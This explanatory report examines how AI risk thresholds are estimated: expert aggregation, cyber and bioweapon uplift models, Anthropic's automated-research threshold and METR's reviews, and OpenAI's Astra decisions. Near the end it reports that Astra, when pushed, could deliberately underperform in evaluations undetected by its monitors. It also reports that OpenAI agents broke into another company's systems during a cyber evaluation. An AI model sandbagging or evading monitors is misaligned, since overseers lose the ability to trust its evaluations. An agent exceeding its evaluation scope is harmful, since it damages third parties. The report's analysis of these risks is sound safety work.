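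The way analysts combine expert estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the annual probability of an attack at 0.1, 0.2 and 5 per cent. The mean is about 1.8 per cent, roughly nine times the median of 0.2 per cent.

Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed an alternative that weights experts by how well they answer questions from their field whose answers the analysts already know. The experts give a range for each answer, and earn a high weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges contained only 10 of 20 true answers, the expert would get little or no weight, because someone with well-judged ranges would be extremely unlikely to miss so many. If this happened to the expert who said 5 per cent, the combined estimate would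 fall to between 0.1 and 0.2.

Weighting works best when the test questions resemble the one that matters, but there is no set of past AI-enabled catastrophes to ask about. The closest substitute is to have experts predict the results of trials. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

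Virologists did worst, with median predictions of 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters did best, with 8 and 16. The groups were small, so the gaps between them may be partly due to chance. Even so, the people who know most about a subject may not make the best estimates.

The institute also asked for the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent overall and 0.18 per cent among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. Using only those 15 answers would have changed the estimate modestly compared with the overall disagreement, since the middle half of all answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Predicting a trial well also may not make someone good at judging rare catastrophes.

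### An estimate for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It estimates that the AI models of the time raised the expected damage from seven of the nine, but advises against using the exact figures to make decisions.

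Anterola and colleagues used a simpler version in July 2026 to compare the harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview with a fixed reference line. They started with an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined British and American surveys of victims with data on security spending. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but that total excludes unreported losses.

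Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they multiplied the number of extra attempts due to AI by the probability that an extra attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 per cent more with it. If 12 per cent of the extra 16 million attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The added harm from all ten types is $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public.

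| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime damage per year | $500 billion | Published estimate based on surveys and spending |
| Division among ten types of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Authors' assumption, fitted to the total |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 2 to 20 per cent | Authors' assumption |
| Success rate of extra attempts, two types of attack on large companies | 60 per cent | Mythos Preview's 6 complete attacks in 10 runs on a simulated network |
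| Success rate of extra attempts, other eight types | 0.1 to 30 per cent | Authors' assumption |
| Exposure under restricted access | 0.1 to 9 per cent of public access | Authors' assumption |

Only the 60 per cent figure comes from testing the AI model, and applying it to attacks on real companies is an assumption. That figure accounts for $18 billion of the total. If the model completed only 2 of 10 runs, as GPT-5.5 did, the total would be $55.9 billion. If it completed none, the total would still be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion reference line, because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI helps with phishing and other common crimes whatever the test result. The estimate is therefore not much use for deciding which models need safeguards, and Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed threshold on it.

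Breaking an attack into steps also gave a conflicting answer. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the separate probabilities for each step and got an 8.4 per cent chance of completing an attack on a large company, about a seventh of the 60 per cent from the simulated network. They note the conflict but do not resolve it.

Another assumption probably makes the total too low. Anterola and colleagues apply AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers improved to the same rates, the six most common types of attack would add roughly another $97 billion.

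### Choosing a reference line

The $1 billion reference line comes from two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Anterola and colleagues, both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. But SB 53 applies its figure to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. A million thefts of $1,000 each would reach $1 billion without any incident coming close to the legal definition. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use the figure only as a rough guide to scale.

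A different threshold could reverse the conclusion. The same $67.9 billion would be below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Within the calculation, the conclusion about public access holds even if the baseline is wrong, since a baseline of $100 billion still gives $13.6 billion of added harm. The conclusion about restricted access is much weaker. Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the model only to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $0.32 billion, but this depends on their assumption that vetting would prevent 91 to 99.9 per cent of the harm, depending on the type of attacker. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access, which Anterola and colleagues offer as a target for auditors to check.

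Defenders can use AI too. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by reducing the added harm from common crimes such as phishing:

| Reduction in added harm from common crimes | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

The total stays above $1 billion in every row, but the table includes only the new harm that AI adds. Defenders could also use AI to stop attacks that would have happened anyway. Preventing 14 per cent of the original $500 billion in harm would offset the entire $67.9 billion. Whether public access would increase cybercrime overall therefore depends on how much AI helps defenders, which Anterola and colleagues do not estimate.

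### Estimates for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological attacks and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold. Analysts can check a cyber estimate against records of break-ins and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has useful data on the number of attempts, the probability of success or the harm per success. No existing test both covers a whole attack and has been validated by outside researchers, and experts haven't published agreed estimates of how AI affects each stage.

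They instead describe what a future threshold might look like. It could apply when AI at least doubles the chance of completing an attack, mainly by helping with stages that depend on materials and laboratory skill. They exclude gains at stages that depend mostly on knowledge because these would leave the overall chance unchanged. This is true only if attackers could already complete those stages without AI, because when the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance.

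Other researchers have relied on judgement to estimate the probability of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

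The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that a test result would raise the risk so much. Its models did not clearly help novices, although one of them had outscored most individual virologists on such a test. But the experts were judging several capabilities together, so the trial doesn't refute their estimate.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic caused by one attacker or a very small group. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the probability that an attack would start an epidemic. Multiplying the result by the likely number of deaths gives the expected harm.

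He then asks what would happen if a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. He estimates that the number of people capable of an attack would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The probability rises less than the number of capable people partly because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people would be less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

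That would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. He concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But his figure is an annual average, while the definition could also refer to the size of one event. The cyber estimate has a similar mismatch.

Righetti's 90 per cent range for the probability is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the change and 0.15 to 13 per cent after it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 per cent before and 0.6 per cent after. The reviewers knew Righetti's figures and may have anchored on them, so their estimates support his less than independent ones would.

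A trial could at least show whether a model meets Righetti's condition. Mid-2025 models showed no sign of meeting it. In the laboratory trial, any benefit was probably well below 10 percentage points, and the participants attempted only some of the necessary tasks.

### Do experts agree more on the change than on the baseline?

If experts agreed on how much AI multiplies risk, they would have something to build on even while disagreeing about the starting level. The median estimates look promising at first:

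| Who made the estimate | Annual probability before | Annual probability after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the institute's 2025 study | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 times |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 times |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| Forecasters in the institute's later survey | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2 times |

The conditions differ between rows. In the last row, forecasters imagined that a repeat of the laboratory trial had found fivefold uplift. Righetti's estimates also leave out accidents, which the institute's later survey included.

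Medians, however, don't show how much individuals disagree. The baselines in the table differ only threefold, but individual answers to the institute's later survey varied far more. To find out whether experts agree on the change, researchers would have to calculate the increase for each expert and compare the results.

The cyber studies give more direct but discouraging evidence. In the malware pilot, every expert started from the same 25 per cent, but they disagreed about whether solving the second-hardest puzzle would add about 8 percentage points or more than 30. In a larger exercise by Murray and colleagues, nine experts estimated AI's effect on one type of ransomware attack. Their estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable models.

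Those experts' estimates also varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent while the other quantities have no upper limit. The mock jurors who set damages in dollars had the same problem of a scale with no upper limit.

Experts can agree on how many times more likely AI makes an attack and still disagree about the absolute risk. Suppose one expert thinks AI would raise the annual probability of an attack from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, and another thinks it would rise from 1 to 5 per cent. Both think AI makes an attack five times as likely, but if a developer's limit were an increase of 1 percentage point, only the second expert would conclude that AI exceeds it. Data at least narrow down the baseline for cybercrime, but for biological attacks experts are unsure about both the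 baseline and the change.

### Does breaking up a guess make it better?

The obvious objection is that these calculations replace one guess with several. Someone who can't judge the probability of a catastrophe directly may be no better at judging five quantities that determine it, and the errors multiply. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If all five are wrong in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 32.

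A company could also adjust the inputs to get the answer it wants. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that limits on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates. Reducing each of five inputs by 20 per cent would cut their product by two-thirds, and each change might look reasonable on its own.

Defenders of the method reply that people can challenge and correct separate estimates. Critics of the $67.9 billion figure can point to the assumption they reject and recalculate the total. They couldn't do this with a verdict that a model gives "significant" help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that analysts can use these estimates to find the steps that hold attackers back, and so decide where to concentrate safeguards. That could be useful even when the total is unreliable.

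After learning the results of the laboratory trial, 65 of the institute's forecasters estimated the risk of a large outbreak again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's forecasts by then, so some may simply have moved towards the majority. Most of them had greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices, but learning this changed their estimates of the overall risk only slightly.

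Cyber estimates should be easier to check. Murray and colleagues predict that each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, so analysts would have good reason to revise the estimate if it didn't happen. Even if attacks did increase that much, analysts would have trouble proving that AI was the cause, because attackers' methods and AI models are changing at the same time.

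*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes storing such estimates in a Bayesian network, which links probabilities so that new evidence about one changes the others. This would make updating more consistent, but it wouldn't fill gaps in the evidence.

Murray and colleagues also use AI models to play the role of experts, which saves time but doesn't establish that the risk estimates are accurate either. The simulated experts' answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers replaced one cyber benchmark with another, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In the ransomware exercise, the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts did, and the gap grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

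Breaking up the estimate is therefore most justified for cyberattacks, where analysts can check several inputs against what happens. For biological attacks, they can test only some inputs. A trial could measure how many people can make a virus with AI's help, but not how many of them would want to use it.

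## Judging thresholds for automated AI research

Developers' thresholds for automated AI research concern how much faster AI improves once AI does part of the research. Evaluators can therefore apply them by comparing the current rate of progress with a past one, without estimating deaths or financial damage. They still have to decide how to measure progress, which past period to use, and how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

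Faster progress could make every other risk worse. Anterola and colleagues point out that defences may not keep up with new models, and that people may understand those models less well and find them harder to control. But automated research has no precedent, so they don't think anyone can yet model how it would lead to harm. A limit on the rate of progress can be set without such a model.

### How the thresholds are worded

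Until April 2026, a model could meet Anthropic's threshold in either of two ways, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One was to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the other was to dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic then defined the doubling more precisely, and changed the definition again in a version that took effect in July. Its August 2026 Risk Report lists the updated threshold among the policy changes.

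| Policy | Past rate used for comparison | Speed required | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | The rate expected "in the absence of significant AI contributions" | Double, observed or expected | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Double, observed or expected | AI plausibly accounts for it |
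| OpenAI, April 2025 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Five times as fast, for several months | The model causes it |
| Google, September 2025 | "Historical rates" | "Substantially accelerating" | Google has used the model to accelerate AI development |

The July wording in the table follows a paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The main change is that evaluators compare progress with a past rate, which they can look up. The April wording had required them to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. But choosing the fastest past rate makes the threshold harder to reach. If capabilities had once improved by 12 points a year on some index and later by 16, the threshold would be 32 points a year rather than 24.

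Google's wording gives evaluators the least guidance because it doesn't specify how much acceleration is substantial. The company reports on two levels, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

### Why faster researchers may not double progress

A model can make each researcher much more productive without doubling the rate of progress. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with five spent coding and five spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 6.25 days, so it is only 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five days. Kwa similarly argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck for Anthropic's engineers, faster coding can raise their output only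 up to a fixed limit.

Progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which a company triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two of those years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would take three years at the old rate.

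In this example, even if algorithms improved 1.6 times as fast, matching the speedup in projects, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast because computing power would still grow at the same rate. A fourfold gain in coding speed would therefore leave the company well short of the threshold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview, judging that making individuals about four times as productive does not double the pace of progress.

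The same arithmetic suggests the threshold might give little warning. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's August report as describing a doubling as a potential early warning of a more extreme danger, an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. If the normal rate is ninefold a year, progress only about three times as fast as normal would produce a thousandfold increase in a year.

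Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its research is led by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company.

A share of this kind can show how quickly AI's role is growing, but it can't be converted directly into a rate of progress. Suppose AI did a quarter of a company's research. If people still did as much as before, total output would be a third higher. If AI only took over work people would otherwise have done, and they didn't use the freed time for more research, output wouldn't have changed.

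### Testing models against Anthropic's researchers

One way to judge automation is to give a model problems that the company's researchers have faced. Anthropic's older tests were no longer much use for this by the time of Mythos Preview, because the model beat the best human performance on all the automated research tasks. The tests couldn't measure how much better it was or reveal what it still couldn't do.

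The August report introduced a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that had come up inside Anthropic and had since been solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, and believes that a model that scored 85 per cent could fully replace its research staff.

| Model | Problems diagnosed |
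|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally | 62.8% |
| Level that Anthropic associates with full replacement | 85% |

Model 2's score of 62.8 per cent covers only the problems left after Anthropic removed the easier ones, so it doesn't mean that the model can do 62.8 per cent of a researcher's job. If Anthropic had started with 100 problems and removed 40, Mythos Preview's score of 54.8 per cent would mean that it diagnosed about 33 of the remaining 60. It could probably have diagnosed the 40 easier ones too, which would make about 73 of the original 100.

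Removing these problems also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because they were the ones it was best at. This may explain part of Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview. The comparison with Mythos 5, which Model 2 beat by 12.5 points, is fairer. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and didn't have this disadvantage, yet it scored 4.5 points lower. That gap may be due to chance. On a test of 100 problems, two equally good models that made unrelated mistakes would differ by at least that much about half the time.

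The 85 per cent cut-off requires an absolute judgement that the scores can't supply. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and a test of known problems doesn't measure that. In June, METR (2026) observed Mythos 5 making poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on in an open-ended research task. A model could therefore reach 85 per cent on CoBench and still be a poor replacement for a senior researcher.

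Outside evaluators also have trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. But it judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

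### Asking the staff

Anthropic's staff use its models every day, so they may notice weaknesses that tests miss. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. If all 16 respondents had thought it was 40 per cent, the survey would have looked unanimous, even though a 40 per cent chance is far too high to rule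 out such a replacement.

Five of the 16 staff initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no".

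Following up only on the high answers can bias the result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose two people misread the question and answered too high, while two others misread it and answered too low. Contacting only the first two would correct their mistakes and leave the low answers uncorrected. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

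METR also objected to the survey's framing. The introduction said the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting participants choose any percentage. It doubted that better wording would solve everything, because its own trials had left it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

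METR's most important objection would apply even to a perfect survey. The survey could show that a model can't replace an entry-level researcher, and so can't fully automate research, but it couldn't rule out that the model might still accelerate research dramatically. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction.

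METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and that it would remain so if every developer had similar models and practices. It based this partly on its own evaluations and partly on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic couldn't have had the evidence from months of use before releasing the model. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other sciences, but wanted it to argue for this explicitly.

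Anthropic surveyed 18 staff for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports that by August, many engineers were saying AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. This is a noticeable change from February, although different people may have answered, and the later models were stronger.

### Looking for a break in the trend

The thresholds now refer to the rate of progress, which neither a task test nor a survey measures. Anthropic measures it with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic chooses a date and divides the slope of the scores after it by the slope before it. A ratio of 2 would mean that the rate of progress had doubled.

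An index with an arbitrary zero and unit works for this purpose because changing either wouldn't change the ratio of the two slopes. But evaluators must assume that a 10-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the index as at the bottom, and nobody can check that directly.

*Section 2*, from the same summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen as the start of the later period. Anthropic could therefore have found from the same scores that progress was slightly less than double the earlier rate or more than four times it.

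Anterola and colleagues make a simpler comparison using scores they read from Anthropic's chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points more than Claude 3 Opus, released 357 days earlier. Mythos Preview also scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast. Measured from Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, progress was 3.3 times as fast.

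Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold, because it believed AI had not caused the jump. That may be right, but the index can't confirm it, because more computing power, a good idea from a human researcher and AI-written code could each produce the same rise in scores. To separate these causes, evaluators would need to know how the company's computing power and staff had changed, and how much work AI had done on the particular advances behind the new model.

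Model 2's result on the index was also very different from its result on CoBench. On the index, it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, a gain that would have taken about a month at the earlier rate of 16 points a year. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the broad range of skills that the index measures.

If he is right, both results could be accurate. A model that is much better at diagnosing research problems but only slightly better at everything else would score well on CoBench and barely change the index. The index is the more direct measure for a threshold about overall progress, but it lags because a model that is good at research can speed up progress only after researchers start using it. Evaluators should treat a jump on CoBench as a reason to expect faster progress, even when the index shows none.

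### A common minimum for all companies

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that every company could adopt. A model would cross it if, for at least three months, capabilities had improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend. Mythos Preview's figure of 2.7 times was well below the threshold.

These numbers are meant to reconcile Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's. If progress runs at double the normal rate for a year, the company makes one extra year of progress. At five times the normal rate for three months, it makes 15 months of progress in three, which is also one extra year. This assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies use the same baseline.

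The two thresholds would still produce different verdicts. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would make three extra years of progress without crossing the proposed minimum, but it would have crossed Anthropic's threshold long before the year ended. A rule based on accumulated extra progress would treat a fast burst the same as a slower, longer acceleration that produced the same amount of extra progress.

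Anterola and colleagues fix the trend to a past period so that recent accelerations can't raise the baseline. They also warn that a company could avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release, because outsiders often know only when a model came out, not when the company began using it.

Their rule doesn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration. They argue that faster progress, whatever its cause, would increase risks such as cyberattacks and so may call for more safeguards. This removes the hardest part of Anthropic's judgement, but it means a company could cross a threshold for automated research by buying more computers.

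### The verdict in November 2026

Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, The Next Web reported. METR read a private version that was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

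A difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the estimates are so uncertain. METR investigated further. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If AI had already been speeding up research during the earlier period, the increase over a rate without much AI would be larger.

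Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so publishing it all might not have produced agreement.

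In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that model had probably not met the threshold.

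Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The wording allows for this because a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. The rate of progress also depends on how a company uses all its models, so it can rise between releases as researchers hand more of their work to them. A developer that checked this threshold only when it released a new model could miss when it was crossed.

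## Deciding when the evidence does not settle the level

Evaluators who compare a model with a threshold can find that it is above, that it is below, or that they can't rule out that it is above. In the third case, developers still have to decide on safeguards, and their decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

In Anthropic's planning trial, the plausible range for the uplift from Claude Opus 4 included the cut-off of 2.8 times, so the trial did not settle whether the model was above or below it. On this evidence, a developer that adds safeguards only after showing that a model is above the cut-off would have left Opus 4 without them, while one that adds safeguards unless it has shown that the model is below would have added them.

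The burden of proof matters even more when a threshold describes a long project. To show that a model can take a team from designing a weapon to using it, evaluators need evidence about every stage, but doubt about one stage is enough to argue that it can't. Suppose evaluators are 90 per cent sure that the model gives enough help with each of six stages. If those judgements are independent, the evaluators can be only 53 per cent sure that it gives enough help with all six (0.9⁶). Nobody can ethically test the whole project, so a developer that waits for proof may not get it before an attack.

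### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose safeguards cost C, and would avert a loss of L if the model has crossed the threshold. If p is the probability that it has crossed, the safeguards avert pL on average. They are worth adding when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that its model is above the threshold exceeds 5 per cent. Even a developer that was 90 per cent sure its model was below the threshold should add them. Evaluators can also use this rule to work out how sure they need to be before ruling a threshold out, which the published thresholds for biological weapons do not specify. They need to be 95 per cent sure if the loss is 20 times the cost, and 99 per cent sure if it is 100 times.

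The formula is simple, but L is an estimate of absolute harm, with all the difficulties that involves. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent half of any added risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The probability at which they become worthwhile then depends on how much risk a model above the threshold adds:

| Added annual probability of a catastrophe | Expected loss averted | Add safeguards if the probability of having crossed exceeds |
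|---|---|---|
| 0.02 percentage points | $100 million | 50% |
| 0.2 percentage points | $1 billion | 5% |
| 2 percentage points | $10 billion | 0.5% |

A hundredfold range like this one is realistic, since forecasters' estimates of the probability of a large outbreak varied even more. The probability that a model has crossed the threshold is also a judgement, since a trial's confidence interval doesn't supply it.

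The rule can still settle some cases. If reasonable people put the probability that the model has crossed the threshold between 20 and 60 per cent, and the break-even point between 1 and 10 per cent, they should all support safeguards. If the two ranges overlap, people may still disagree about safeguards, but the developer at least knows which number to argue about.

A company may also get a different answer from the public. In the middle row, if the company would bear only a twentieth of the loss, its expected loss would be $50 million, the same as the cost of the safeguards. It would then gain nothing commercially by adding them, even if it were certain that the model had crossed. This is a reason for companies to commit themselves in advance and for outsiders to check their decisions.

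### Opus 4 and OpenAI's "High" models

Anthropic used the same reasoning, without the calculation, in its decision about Opus 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and it could manage the safeguards, which included classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

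OpenAI also acted before it had proof. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High", even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

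Treating a model as "High" is a decision about safeguards, and doesn't necessarily mean the company has concluded that the model is dangerous. This caution is sensible, but it makes the label less informative. If a company treats five models in a row as "High", outsiders can't tell whether it found any of them clearly above the threshold. Developers could avoid this by publishing the finding and the decision separately, for example "not ruled out, safeguards applied".

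### Astra

OpenAI made this decision much faster for its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

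OpenAI restricted work on the model and reported at the time that it had begun monitoring all the model's uses as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 18 August it announced a broader slowdown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety.

This doesn't show that an unresolved threshold is enough to stop training, because the slowdown had another reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the preliminary evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week training pause to the incident and adds that the company held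 back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI restarted the main run on 28 August.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

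Much of this evidence is absolute. An attack on a real browser either works or fails, so evaluators can learn what Astra can do without comparing it with an earlier model. OpenAI still had to decide whether such results amounted to success against "many" critical systems. Evaluators of biological risk have no equivalent test, which helps explain why Anthropic was still uncertain about its models nine months after releasing Opus 4.

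OpenAI then had to judge whether its safeguards reduced the risk to a level low enough for release. In its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large relative improvement, but if attempts were independent, someone who made five would get past the refusals at least once about 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers, monitoring and limits on access.

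The company released the model on 3 September, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses. This lost work belongs in C, and it could be large. If defenders leave flaws unfixed because they can't use the model, the safeguards cause some harm of the kind they are meant to prevent.

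OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, so this doesn't show that the model hides its abilities unprompted. But it could make later thresholds harder to rule out, because a low score is weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold if the model could have scored low on purpose.

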